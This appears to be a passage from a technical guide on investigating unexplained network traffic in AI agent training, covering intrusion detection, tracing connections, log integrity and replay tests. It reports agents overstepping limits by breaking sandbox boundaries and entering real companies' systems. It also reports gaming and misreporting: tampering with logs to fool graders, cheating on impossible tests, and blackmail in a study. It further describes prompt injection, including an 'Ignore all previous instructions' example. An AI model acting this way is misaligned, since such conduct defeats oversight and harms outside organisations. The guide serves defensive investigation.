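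Some of these attack tools may be detectable for now. Google's analysts say the tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces in traffic and code, but the analysts expect them to become stealthier.

A better test is whether the developer's own model server produced the commands. An outsider's agent usually runs on a model elsewhere, so its commands won't appear in the developer's transcripts. But intruders sometimes steal access to models. The intruder Brucato and Clark describe checked that the victim was not recording model requests, then used nine of the models available through the victim's cloud account. Investigators should therefore search the model server's log for requests that don't belong to any known episode.

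An AI agent can also be an outside intruder if it enters another organization's network. The intruders Hugging Face investigated after its July 2026 break-in were OpenAI's agents.

### What a clean search proves

A statement that investigators found no sign of intrusion is only as good as their chance of finding one. Suppose they think at the outset that there is a 30 percent chance of an intruder. If their search would detect nine intrusions out of ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 4 percent. If it would detect only three out of ten, the chance falls to just 23 percent. (Both figures assume that the search never raises a false alarm.)

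Investigators can estimate their detection rate by having a colleague stage a few harmless intrusions without telling the people who will search the logs. The colleague might log in from an unfamiliar address, add an SSH key to a host or submit a Ray job from outside.

Before a clean search counts as good evidence, investigators need all of these records:

- cloud audit logs for every account and region, including regions the developer doesn't normally use
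- login and process records from the host machines, copied to separate storage as the machines produced them
- flow logs and DNS query logs, with incoming as well as outgoing connections
- the Kubernetes audit log and the job history of Ray or any other scheduler
- the package mirror's download log and a list of the software in every image
- logs from the code repository and the system that builds the images
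- the model server's request log

Each record has to cover the affected machines without unexplained gaps. A gap may have an ordinary cause, such as a full disk, but someone or something may also have turned off the monitoring, as the malware on Alibaba Cloud did.

The records also have to begin before the intruder could have entered, which may be long before the first alert. In one intrusion Microsoft investigated, the attacker tested the server several days before running any code on it. Akamai reports that the group behind the LiteLLM attack used a token it had stolen three weeks earlier. The second ShadowRay campaign may have run for 14 months before Oligo noticed it. Amazon's cloud keeps 90 days of basic audit history by default, which would cover the first two delays but not the third. If a machine or image is older than the logs, engineers can rebuild it from trusted sources and compare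 the rebuilt copy with the original.

Searching for a known malicious package is not enough to rule out an intrusion, because the package may be gone while the stolen keys still work. Datadog Security Labs advises anyone who installed the malicious LiteLLM versions to assume that all credentials on the machine were exposed, and to look for signs of persistence, outbound traffic and Kubernetes activity.

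In the invented case of the four unexplained uploads, suppose the audit, login and mirror logs go back six months and contain nothing unusual, but nobody recorded which processes ran inside the sandboxes. The team can report that it found no unfamiliar login or key use in that period, which makes a stolen key or a break-in over SSH unlikely. It still can't rule out an intrusion, because a malicious program could have been in the image from the start.

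### How much each sign is worth

The ratings below assume that investigators have already removed the harmless explanations.

| Sign | Where to look | Strength as evidence of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic before the first episode or after the last | Flow log, scheduler and episode records | Moderate, because an agent from an earlier run may have left a program behind |
| Traffic from a machine that hosted no agent | Flow log and scheduler records | Moderate, or strong if no sandbox could reach the machine |
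| Login or key use from an unfamiliar address | Cloud audit log and SSH login records | Strong if the owner denies it and no agent could read the key |
| Open management port | Firewall settings | Weak |
| Job submitted through that port from outside | Flow log and the service's job history | Strong |
| Mining traffic or a common mining program | DNS query log, process records and disk snapshot | Very weak |
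| Wallet or custom malware from a known campaign | Disk snapshot and memory copy | Strong that an outsider's code ran, but weak on how it arrived |
| Scheduled job inside a sandbox | Disk snapshot | Weak |
| New cloud account, or new SSH key on a host | Cloud audit log and host disk | Strong if no agent had the necessary access |
| Disabled monitoring or missing logs | Central log storage and cloud audit log | Weak to moderate, because an agent could also do it |
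| Great speed or scale, or AI-written code | Timestamps and recovered files | None |

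## How is a connection traced to the episode that opened it?

Investigators trace a connection to its episode by following it back from the firewall, through the machine and the sandbox, to the process that opened it and then to the tool call that started that process. Each step needs its own record, and a missing record usually stops the trace. In the hypothetical case of the four unexplained uploads, engineers have found the gap in the firewall and investigators have seen no sign of a break-in, so investigators next need to find out which episodes the uploads came from.

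### From the alert to the tool call

1. Copy the time, addresses, ports and protocol from the firewall alert, and convert the time to UTC.
2. Find the connection in the flow log. The two addresses, the two ports and the protocol together identify it.
3. If the source address belongs to a gateway, use the gateway's translation record to find the internal address and port it replaced. If it belongs to a mirror or proxy, use that service's request log to find who asked for the connection.
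4. In the cloud provider's records, look up which machine held the internal address at that moment.
5. In the cluster manager's records, look up which sandbox on the machine was using that address or port.
6. In the host's process records, find the process that opened the connection. Follow its parent, and the parent's parent, back to the small program that receives the agent's commands.
7. Match the command to a tool call in the transcript, by its ID if the system assigns one and otherwise by its text and time.
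8. Take the episode's number, task and checkpoint from the training software's records.

Some steps will leave several candidates, such as two sandboxes that contacted the same address in the same minute. Investigators should keep all of them, even if one has a more suspicious transcript than the others. They should also repeat the search in reverse, from the tool call to the network records. If a transcript contains three upload commands and the flow log shows one upload, either the match is wrong or a record is incomplete.

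| Link | What breaks it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Public address to internal address | Many machines share one public address | Keep the gateway's translation records, including ports |
| Proxy to sandbox | The proxy makes the request, so the firewall logs only the proxy's address | Tag every proxy request with the episode's identity |
| Address to sandbox | The cluster deletes the sandbox and reuses its address | Save the start and end of every address assignment outside the cluster |
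| Sandbox to process | The process has exited | Run a sensor that records each process's connections |
| Process to tool call | The command runs later, from a scheduled job | Label files and processes with the tool call that produced them |
| Credential to episode | Many runs share one credential | Issue one short-lived credential per episode |
| Any record to the next | Clocks disagree | Synchronise the clocks and measure the remaining error |
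| All links | The workload can edit the record | Send a copy at once to storage the workload cannot write to |

Engineers can measure the clock error by making one marked connection from a test sandbox and comparing its timestamps in the different logs.

The training software can give each episode a unique number when it launches the sandbox and attach that number to the address record, the credential, the proxy requests and the transcript. Investigators can then match these records by searching for the number instead of comparing times.

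An identity is much less useful for tracing a connection if agents can borrow another identity or create a new one. OpenAI removed the shared mirror credential from new research workloads on July 5 and 6, but by July 9 the rebuilt mirror was issuing one-year access tokens to anonymous requests. Agents had also created their own accounts on the mirror and shared credentials on their message board, so a log entry under one of those accounts could have come from any agent that had read the board. It is safer for the host machine to attach the identity to the traffic, outside the sandbox, where an agent can't copy or change it.

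A trace may also identify only one side of an exchange. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case disclosed by OpenAI in which agents were building a spreadsheet together using only local files. A fault prevented them from opening each other's files, so they shared the spreadsheet by uploading it to a public file-sharing site. Tracing the upload would identify the agent that sent the file but miss the one that downloaded it. Once investigators know the destination, they should search for every other episode that contacted it.

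### What flow logs blur or leave out

A flow log writes one line for each group of packets a connection sends or receives within a set period. On Amazon's cloud this period is up to 10 minutes by default, according to AWS's *Flow log records*, though engineers can choose one minute, and some newer machines always use one minute or less. Each line gives the times of the first and last packets in the group, but the recorded times can be up to 60 seconds late, so engineers could pick the wrong sandbox on a busy cluster.

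Alibaba's cloud also groups traffic into 10-minute windows by default, with one-minute and five-minute windows as options. According to Alibaba Cloud's *VPC flow log*, a lasting connection produces six lines an hour at the default setting and 60 at the one-minute setting. A reverse tunnel would produce this pattern, and investigators need the first line because only that line shows when the tunnel opened. Recording can start late on a new network interface, typically by less than 10 minutes. Sandboxes often last less than 20 minutes, so if each one gets its own interface, the log could miss much of the time it runs.

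Azure collects its logs at one-minute intervals, according to Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs*. Google's default interval is five seconds, but Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* explains that the system samples packets at a rate customers cannot control. Because connections with more packets are more likely to appear in the log, a port scan that sends one or two packets to each machine could leave few traces, while a two-megabyte upload, at roughly 1,400 packets, is much more likely to appear. Depending on how engineers set up the log, Google may then discard half of the entries by default.

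Because of the sampling, the volumes in Google's log are estimates. Sachs and Raz (2025) say in *VPC Flow Logs* that single records are approximate but totals over many records are highly accurate, and that about 100,000 packets are enough to identify the main sources of traffic. A file in the sandbox may therefore match an upload even if it is slightly smaller than the volume in the log.

An entry in Google's flow log doesn't prove that traffic left the network, because Google samples outgoing packets before applying the firewall rules that might block them. The log also doesn't show which side opened a connection. On Amazon's cloud, investigators can work this out from an optional log field that records TCP flags, the markers that computers exchange when they start and end a connection.

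The default format on Amazon's cloud leaves out that field and others that help with tracing, such as the original address behind an intermediate one and the ID of a container in Amazon's container service. AWS says engineers cannot change the format of an existing flow log, so they have to choose these fields before an incident. Without the original address, traffic from a source address that doesn't belong to the network interface appears under the interface's main address, so 3,200 containers on one machine could all look like one sender.

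Flow logs omit some traffic. Amazon's omits some name lookups. Google's omits traffic between containers on the same machine unless engineers turn on an extra setting, so an agent could attack a neighbouring sandbox without appearing in the log.

### Finding the process

In the invented case, each sandbox is a virtual machine with its own IPv6 address, so no gateway hides which sandbox a connection came from. The launch records link those addresses to four episodes, and each upload began while the agent was running a build command. The trace goes no further because a build starts dozens of programs, some from packages the agent had installed, and nobody recorded which program opened each connection.

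Bühler and colleagues point out that the smallest unit in a transcript is a single action. If an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the transcript contains only the command, not which files the script read or where it sent them. Closer reading can't reveal those details. The researchers' tool instead records the network traffic and the system calls (requests to the operating system) of the agent and every process it starts.

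They also found that among the tasks agents passed on all three attempts, 18 percent of cases included activity unrelated to the task. Investigators should therefore search high-scoring episodes as well as failed ones.

Recording processes still leaves the job of connecting them to the model's output. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, do this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Their tool looks for three clues:

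- The process descends from the agent's own process.
- It acted within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's reply.
- Its arguments, such as a file name or web address, appeared in that reply.

In one test, a project's instructions sent an agent to a web page with a hidden prompt that led it to send a system file to an outside server. The tool recorded this whole chain of events and condensed 521 events to 37. The tool slowed the agent by 2.9 percent on average.

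These clues fail when the action comes much later. An agent can write a script and schedule it to run in an hour. The operating system's scheduler then starts the script as a process that isn't descended from the agent's. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by labeling each interaction with the model and passing the label to everything the resulting commands touch. A file the agent writes gets the label, and so do any process that later runs the file and any connection that process opens. In the paper's test of a delayed reverse shell, the label led back to the interaction that had produced the script.

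Bao and colleagues measured slowdowns of 4.5 to 8 percent. They tested only two attacks and have not measured how often the labels miss a real link or mark an innocent process. Marking innocent processes is a particular concern on a busy machine, because labels can spread from file to process to file until they cover almost everything. Both research teams measured the slowdown on a single server, so it is unknown for a host with thousands of sandboxes.

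The cluster's design also limits these tools because they read the model's replies on the machine where the agent's software runs. That would suit a system like ROME's but not Amazon's, where the agent's software runs outside the sandbox. In Amazon's system, the worker would have to send the tool call's ID into the sandbox with each command.

Virtual machines isolate an agent more strongly than containers do, but they can make its processes harder to record. A sensor in the host's kernel can watch every container, but it can't see individual processes inside a virtual machine. The sensor then has to run inside the virtual machine, where an agent with full administrative rights might switch it off. Engineers can compensate by streaming the records out as the sensor produces them and raising an alert if the stream stops.

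### How much does a match in time prove?

When process records are missing, investigators often have to rely on timing. The ROME researchers, for example, published a comparison of timestamps. A match in time is weaker evidence if it could easily have happened by chance.

Suppose a firewall raises 24 alerts, all during episodes in which an agent was using tools. If such episodes fill 95 percent of the time, the probability that 24 alerts with an unrelated cause would all fall inside them is 0.95^24, or about 0.29, so the overlap could easily be a coincidence. If the episodes fill only 30 percent of the time, the probability is 0.3^24, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

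The second figure assumes that the 24 alerts are independent, but alerts usually come in bursts because one program may try to connect many times in a minute. If the 24 alerts came in four bursts, there are only four independent events, and the right figure is 0.3^4, or about 0.008. This is still fairly strong evidence, but much weaker than 3 in 10 trillion would be.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence by dividing its probability under one explanation by its probability under another. If the agent's commands caused all the alerts, a perfect match was certain, so its probability is 1. If the cause was unrelated and each of the four bursts had a 30 percent chance of matching, the probability is 0.0081. The match is therefore about 123 times more probable if the agent's commands caused the alerts than if the cause was unrelated.

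| Share of time filled by tool-using episodes | Independent events | Probability of a perfect match by chance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24 | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 4 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 24 | About 3 in 10 trillion | About 3.5 trillion |
| 30% | 4 | 0.008 | 123 |

Investigators multiply the ratio by the odds they gave the explanation beforehand. If they thought there was a 25 percent chance that the agent's commands were responsible (odds of 1 to 3), a ratio of 3.4 raises the chance to about 53 percent, and a ratio of 123 raises it to about 98 percent.

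A ratio in the trillions can't be taken at face value, because investigators make mistakes much more often than 3 times in 10 trillion. They may have misread a time zone, for example, or left out alerts that did not fit. If the chance that such a mistake produced a false match is even 1 in 1,000, the real ratio can't be much above 1,000.

It can be hard to decide where one burst of alerts ends and the next begins. Investigators can avoid the problem by shifting the whole series of alerts by a random number of whole days, many times over, and counting how often the shifted series fits the episodes as well as the original does. The bursts stay intact because all the alerts move together. Each alert also keeps its time of day, so the test allows for daily routines, such as an intruder and a training team who both happen to work at night.

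Imprecise timestamps weaken the evidence further. Suppose each episode lasts 17 minutes and episodes fill 30 percent of the time, so one starts about every 57 minutes. If a connection's time is known only to within a 10-minute window, and investigators count any overlap as a match, each episode in effect covers 27 minutes. The share of time covered rises from 30 to about 48 percent, and the ratio for four bursts falls from 123 to about 19.

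### Matching one sandbox instead of "some episode"

On a large cluster, some agent is nearly always using a tool. If 1,000 sandboxes are running at once, tool-using episodes cover practically 100 percent of the time, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Matching alerts to "some episode" then provides no evidence, however many alerts there are.

A match with one particular sandbox is far stronger evidence. Suppose investigators search the transcripts and find that only one of the 1,000 sandboxes had an agent that wrote a command to contact the suspicious address. The network records then show that the connection came from that sandbox. If the command was unrelated to the connection, and every sandbox was equally likely to be the source, this would happen one time in 1,000. A single match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, compared with 123 for four bursts that match some episode on a much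 quieter cluster.

The calculation is valid only if the two searches are independent. An investigator who starts with the sandbox in the flow log and then reads its transcript for suspicious activity will often find some, because agents run many odd commands. One person should pick the candidate sandboxes from the transcripts without seeing the network records, while another traces the connection.

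### What timing cannot show

Timing can't distinguish connections opened by an agent from those opened by software that starts with its sandbox. If a poisoned image opens a connection whenever the cluster launches a sandbox, every connection will fall inside an episode and come from a sandbox with an agent in it. Both explanations predict this match, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, although either explains it much better than coincidence does.

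The timing of connections within an episode can help show whether the agent's commands or a background program opened them. Sandboxes mostly wait for the model, and in the runs Yan and colleagues sampled, commands were running for only 9 to 26 percent of the time. Suppose the figure is 20 percent and a background program opens four connections at times unrelated to the agent's commands. The probability that all four coincide with commands is 0.2^4, or 0.0016, so such a match would suggest that the commands opened them. Connections that always begin 30 seconds after launch, whatever the agent is doing, would instead suggest a background program.

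Timing still can't distinguish a connection the model asked for from one made by a program that its command happened to start. In the invented case, all four uploads coincided with a build command, so an independent background program is unlikely to have made them. But the timing is equally consistent with a malicious package that runs during builds and with uploads the agent intended.

### Can investigators trust the records?

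The transcript is often the easiest record to falsify. In many systems the agent's own software writes it, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that the transcript is stored in files the agent's tools can modify. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite, and recommends storage that accepts new entries but not changes to old ones.

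OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs so that the automated grader would not detect their cheating. One method was to abuse context compaction, the process that shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. OpenAI observed attempts to alter the tool records, but none affected the copies that graders and monitors read. It also found little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers.

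This is good evidence for keeping a separate copy, but it covers only the attempts that OpenAI noticed. The deceptions were easier to find because the models discussed them openly in their written reasoning. Comparing the agent's copy with the separate one would reveal a changed entry even if the model had written nothing about it.

Developers often protect logs with a hash chain, in which every entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. But someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain from the start. As a remedy, *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes regularly saving the latest fingerprint to external storage that nobody can overwrite.

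An unbroken chain proves that nobody changed the log's entries, but it can't reveal an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have been using the account.

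*Hearsay* (2026) compared two ways of checking the log kept by an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in that log. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the log caught none of them, while a second log kept outside the harness caught all 28. The outside log captures every request to the model and every reply, and a program compares it with the harness's log. Entries missing from the harness's log are omissions, and entries that appear only there are fabrications or rewrites.

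The program is essential, because people or models who were only given the outside log to read answered questions no better than before. Most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words, and an outside log proves that the agent produced those words but not that they were true. A training team can run the same comparison between its transcripts and the model server's log, then check both against the process and network records. The team has to allow for gaps in the flow log, since a tool call with no matching traffic may be fabricated, or Google's sampling may have missed the traffic.

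When a record is missing, Zhao recommends giving a verdict of "undecidable" and naming the record that would have settled the question. For the four uploads, investigators can write that the connections came from four identified episodes while a build command was running, but that they can't identify the program responsible because nobody kept process records.

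## Did the model choose the action, or run something it was given?

Tracing a connection to an episode identifies the agent that was working at the time, but not who or what initiated the connection. The model may have written the command itself, run task code that already contained it, installed a package with hidden code, or followed an instruction that somebody planted in a file or web page. The repairs for these are, in order, retraining the model, correcting the task, replacing any keys the package stole, and removing the planted text.

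### One upload, four explanations

In the invented case, agents in four episodes were running a build command when something uploaded two megabytes to a storage company. No sensor was recording processes at the time, so the table shows what one would have recorded under each explanation. The build command would look the same under every explanation.

| Explanation | Transcript | Process tree |
|---|---|---|
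| The model wrote the upload | An earlier tool call adds an upload line to the build file, and the company's address appears nowhere before that | The build tool starts an ordinary upload program |
| The task's code contained it | The agent never writes the line, because the build file already has it | The build tool starts an ordinary upload program |
| A package's hidden code made it | The agent installs a package, and the address appears nowhere | The build tool starts the package's code, which opens the connection |
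| The model obeyed a planted instruction | The agent reads a help file that says to send the finished build away for "verification", then adds the upload line | The build tool starts an ordinary upload program |

The process tree identifies only the package. To tell the other three apart, investigators compare the build file with the copy in the sandbox image, which shows whether the agent added the line. They then search the transcript for the first appearance of the address. If it first appears in the model's output, the model remembered it or made it up, but if it first appears in a tool result, the model probably copied it from there. A text search can miss an address that a program assembles from pieces.

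Copying an address from a file doesn't prove that the agent obeyed an attacker. Project documentation contains many instructions that agents are supposed to follow, such as downloading a data file before running the tests, so investigators have to judge whose purpose the instruction served. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the hidden prompt presented stealing a system file as a necessary build step, so the agent's command would have looked like part of the job.

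### Code hidden in packages

A malicious Python package can act when someone installs it, when a program imports it or when a program calls one of its functions. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94.4 percent of the malicious packages its researchers found acted at installation and 4.2 percent on import. The usual sign is therefore a connection during an install command, but a malicious package can also make its first connection when a test imports it.

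*Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), an analysis of 370 packages, describes attackers taking over the hooks that Python calls when a package is installed or built. Code run this way could explain the uploads in the invented case. The study lists 76 entries for suspicious connections but only two for mining pools, so if a package was behind the ROME mining, it probably downloaded a miner or let in an intruder rather than contacting a pool itself.

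An internal package mirror does not guarantee safety. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages in the major PyPI mirrors.

Engineers can install a suspect package in an empty sandbox and watch what it does. *DySec* (2025) automates this with kernel sensors that record system calls, network traffic and other behaviour during installation. It flagged 11 packages that PyPI had classified as harmless, and the researchers checked them by hand and confirmed that six were malicious. Someone should therefore read a flagged package's code before concluding that it caused the network activity.

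### Testing for a planted instruction

A suspicious sentence in the transcript may not have caused the action, because the model might have done the same thing without it. *AgentSentry* (2026) tests this by replaying the moment just after a tool result several times, varying whether the user's request is masked and whether the suspicious text is removed.

In the invented case, if the agent still adds the upload line when investigators mask its task, but stops when they remove the sentence about verification, then that sentence caused it to add the line. If the agent adds the line even without the sentence, the task or the model's own tendencies are a better explanation.

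Investigators who don't know which text to suspect can remove one passage at a time and measure how the action changes, as *CausalArmor* (2026) does. *AttriGuard* (2026) instead reduces how strongly all tool results can steer the agent, while keeping the facts it needs for the task, and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call. Researchers built both tools to stop attacks as they happen, but the same comparisons can help investigators afterwards.

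In a case study, *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) used a similar analysis to trace an agent's leak of private address data to one sentence in an email, which began "Ignore all previous instructions". A planted instruction that reads like ordinary documentation would probably be harder to isolate.

### The replay grid

Replays need a sealed copy of the sandbox with no working credentials. A fake server on a simulated network replaces the real destination. The grid shows what to expect if only one explanation is true.

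| Test | Model's own command | Task code | Hidden package code | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the recorded commands without a model | Traffic returns | Traffic returns | Traffic returns | Traffic returns |
| Run the same model on the same task many times | Returns in some runs | Returns when the agent runs the code | Returns when the agent installs the package | Returns in some runs where the agent reads the text |
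| Swap the task | May return | Stops | Stops, unless the new task also leads to the package | Stops |
| Swap the model | Frequency often changes | Returns when the new model runs the code | Returns when the new model installs the package | Frequency often changes |
| Remove the suspect file or package | Still returns in some runs | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Replaying the recorded commands lets engineers attach the sensors that were missing the first time. It can't show which explanation is right, because the recording includes any command the model wrote. If the traffic doesn't return, the recording may be incomplete or the environment may have changed.

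If the traffic appears with every model and stops when engineers remove one file, that file is probably the cause. Engineers still need to know whether the file ran as code or the model read it as text, which they can test by running the file without a model or by deleting only the suspicious sentence. If one model produces the traffic on many unrelated tasks, the cause is probably a tendency of that model. If many models produce it on a single task and no file seems responsible, the cause is probably the task itself, perhaps because something the models need is missing.

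In the invented case, engineers replay the commands from all four episodes with a process sensor running. Each time, the same package's build hook collects the sandbox's keys and files and uploads them. A different model triggers the upload every time it installs the package, and only when it does. The agents chose the package, but whoever wrote the hook was responsible for the upload. The team should treat the keys as stolen, but the uploads are no reason to retrain the model.

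Rerunning a whole episode can take hours, so starting partway through is often faster. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method that resets the environment to its exact state before one step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent generate everything that follows. Investigators can repeat this several times and count how many continuations end in the same connection. The count doesn't measure how often a fresh run would reach that point, and Anthropic cautions that a model may misbehave in such replays partly because it is continuing what the transcript already contains.

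### When a replay misleads

Models choose their words partly at random, so a rare action may not recur when investigators repeat a run. In *Why do models task game*, an investigation of coding agents that fake success, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard load faster without changing its appearance. In 2 of 77 runs, it knowingly submitted a version that looked wrong after noticing that the automated checks would miss the fault. At that rate, investigators would need about 114 new runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again.

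Comparisons between models need even more runs. Suppose the original model makes the upload in 6 of 100 runs and another model makes it in 1 of 100. If both models were equally likely to make it, the seven uploads would still split at least this unevenly about one time in eight.

Training also keeps changing the model. A checkpoint saved after training on the affected episodes may repeat the action more or less often than the checkpoint that produced them. In some systems, the model server receives new weights during a long episode, so no single checkpoint produced the whole transcript.

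The replay environment may also differ from the original. *CHASE* (2026) analyzes a malicious package called ethereim, which first checks whether the computer runs Windows. If so, it decrypts a hidden program that downloads more code from a website and runs it. The package would seem harmless in a Linux sandbox. Even on Windows, a replay would get no further than the download attempt if the website had closed. A replay in which nothing harmful happens is therefore weak evidence that a package is safe.

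Sealing the network for a replay can change what an agent does. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions on network access, files and privileges. Runs that hit a blocked connection averaged 10.5 refusals, mostly because the agents kept trying. If the original connection succeeded but the simulated network refuses it, the replay may produce a burst of probing that never happened in the real episode, so the simulated server should answer as the real one did.

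### What written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a motive stated in that reasoning is weak evidence of the model's purpose.

In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model acknowledges using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that results differ between models and tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task well, but that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

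Models can also state motives that have little effect on what they do. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model could use blackmail. They removed individual sentences from the reasoning, generated 100 continuations for each and counted the outcomes. If the same idea reappeared later, they removed it again. Removing statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

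The same researchers found that an influence can spread through a model's reasoning without the model mentioning it. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and pasted it into a prompt without the hint. The model's answers still shifted towards the hinted answer, usually a little more with each sentence of the pasted reasoning. A planted instruction might work in the same way, leaving no single sentence that would reveal it to investigators.

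Editing a model's reasoning by hand is an unreliable way to test whether that reasoning affected its action. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, but these sentences had almost no effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated itself at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. If investigators insert a doubt by hand and see no change, a similar doubt may still affect the action when the model generates it.

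A model's silence about what it did is also weak evidence. *Why do models task game* reports that models often misrepresented their work without planning any deception in their reasoning, which might contain only a line like "Let me summarize what I've done." Investigators can at least ask the model what it did. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models coding tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, and found 55 cases of cheating. In all 55, the model disclosed the cheat when asked for a final report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which accounted for 52 of the cases, never mentioned it in their visible text unless asked. But Anthropic found with its own models that the wording of a question can change the answer.

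The model's reasoning is better evidence of what it was trying to do than of why. If the model works out the ports for a tunnel in its reasoning just before a tool call opens one, it meant to open the tunnel, and no package did so secretly. The model may still have been acting on a planted instruction.

### Why did the model do it?

The transcript, process records and replays provide evidence that the model acted, but even a complete set doesn't explain why. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for linking model calls to their effects. It says that these links show how records are connected, and it makes no claim about whose intention caused an action.

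The reason for the model's action determines which repair will last. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. A filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough if the model was confused and trying to make the system faster, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way around the filter. *Model Incrimination* recommends listing the possible explanations before testing any of them, since confusion can produce the same action as bad intent. For unexpected traffic, the list should include at least four explanations.

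| Possible reason | What to change in the replay | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | What the model believes its grader wants or can check | The action follows the grader's wishes, even against the user's |
| A blocked task | Supply the missing file, tool or access | The action becomes rare |
| Imitation of training data | Use a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning | The action is already about as common |
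| Error | Correct the mistaken fact or clarify the instruction | The action stops |

A test for reward-seeking has to distinguish pleasing the grader from pleasing the user. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader likes a certain coding style, and the model adopts it. The model might be pleasing the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses this by instilling contrasting beliefs in which the grader and the user want different things. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported using such beliefs on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more. The method instills beliefs by training the model on invented documents, so the tested model is no longer exactly the one from the incident.

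A test for error can also be inconclusive. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that if clearer instructions stop an unwanted action, the original instructions may have been ambiguous, but if the action becomes more common when the model's goals conflict with its operators', a deeper problem is more likely. In the institute's large study, changing the clarity of the instructions and changing the goal conflict had effects of similar size.

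Ghosh's results are similarly mixed. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks. Telling it not to write special cases for the tests reduced this to 1, which suggests that it usually follows a stated rule. But adding "This session is recorded." instead reduced it to 6 without stating any rule, so the prospect of being checked also seems to have mattered.

### When the task can't be solved

A blocked task is the easiest of these reasons to check. Investigators can run a known correct solution under the network rules in force at the time. Davidovich and colleagues did this for 89 tasks under their strictest rules. The standard solution still worked for 50 tasks, and the researchers found another permitted solution for 32. The remaining seven were impossible. If the standard solution fails, the agent may still have had a legitimate way to finish, so investigators have reason to look further.

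The agents learned of the restrictions only by running into them. They hit at least one block in 14.4 percent of runs on tasks where the standard solution still worked, 51.6 percent where they needed a different one and 67.8 percent where no solution existed. On the solvable tasks, the restrictions barely increased how often agents stopped early. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of one agent and found that its extra costs came almost entirely from building workarounds. However, a blocked connection can be an ordinary attempt to download a tool.

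Agents may continue with a task even after they recognise that it is impossible. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent should report that it cannot complete the task.

Some agents break explicit rules. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security exercises that an agent could complete only by breaking the stated limits. In one, the agent had to find a code in a restricted helpdesk ticket without changing who owned the ticket, but it could read the ticket only by using an internal function to make itself the owner. Across eight models, the researchers estimated that agents broke the limits in 13 to 66 percent of runs. They regard these rates as an upper bound for ordinary work, where a permitted route usually exists.

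An agent given an impossible task may cheat without using the network. In Ghosh's experiments, every cheat was a change to the code that made it fit the faulty test. Some honest runs tried to reach the network, in part to install a common Python package. An investigator who treated every connection attempt as a sign of cheating would have mistaken those honest runs for cheating ones.

Some models are much more likely than others to try to cross a sandbox boundary when it blocks their task. Anthropic gave eight Claude models simulated coding tasks, outside cybersecurity, that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking a sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none, so a blocked task alone doesn't fully explain the behavior. Anthropic suspects that the difference comes mainly from reward hacking, in which a model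 learns from flawed training tasks to score well by unintended means, but it has not confirmed this.

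## Can a configuration error and agent misbehaviour both be the cause?

A configuration error and an agent's misbehaviour can both contribute to the same incident. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, an error gave Claude models a path to the internet, and the models used it to enter the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had full transcripts from the start, yet its view of what had gone wrong changed within six weeks.

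All four incidents happened during evaluation, not training. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the practice environments. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't limit where a model could search.

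| Model | What else in the exercise contributed | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Entered the real company's systems, took credentials and user data, and in one run deleted a user account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
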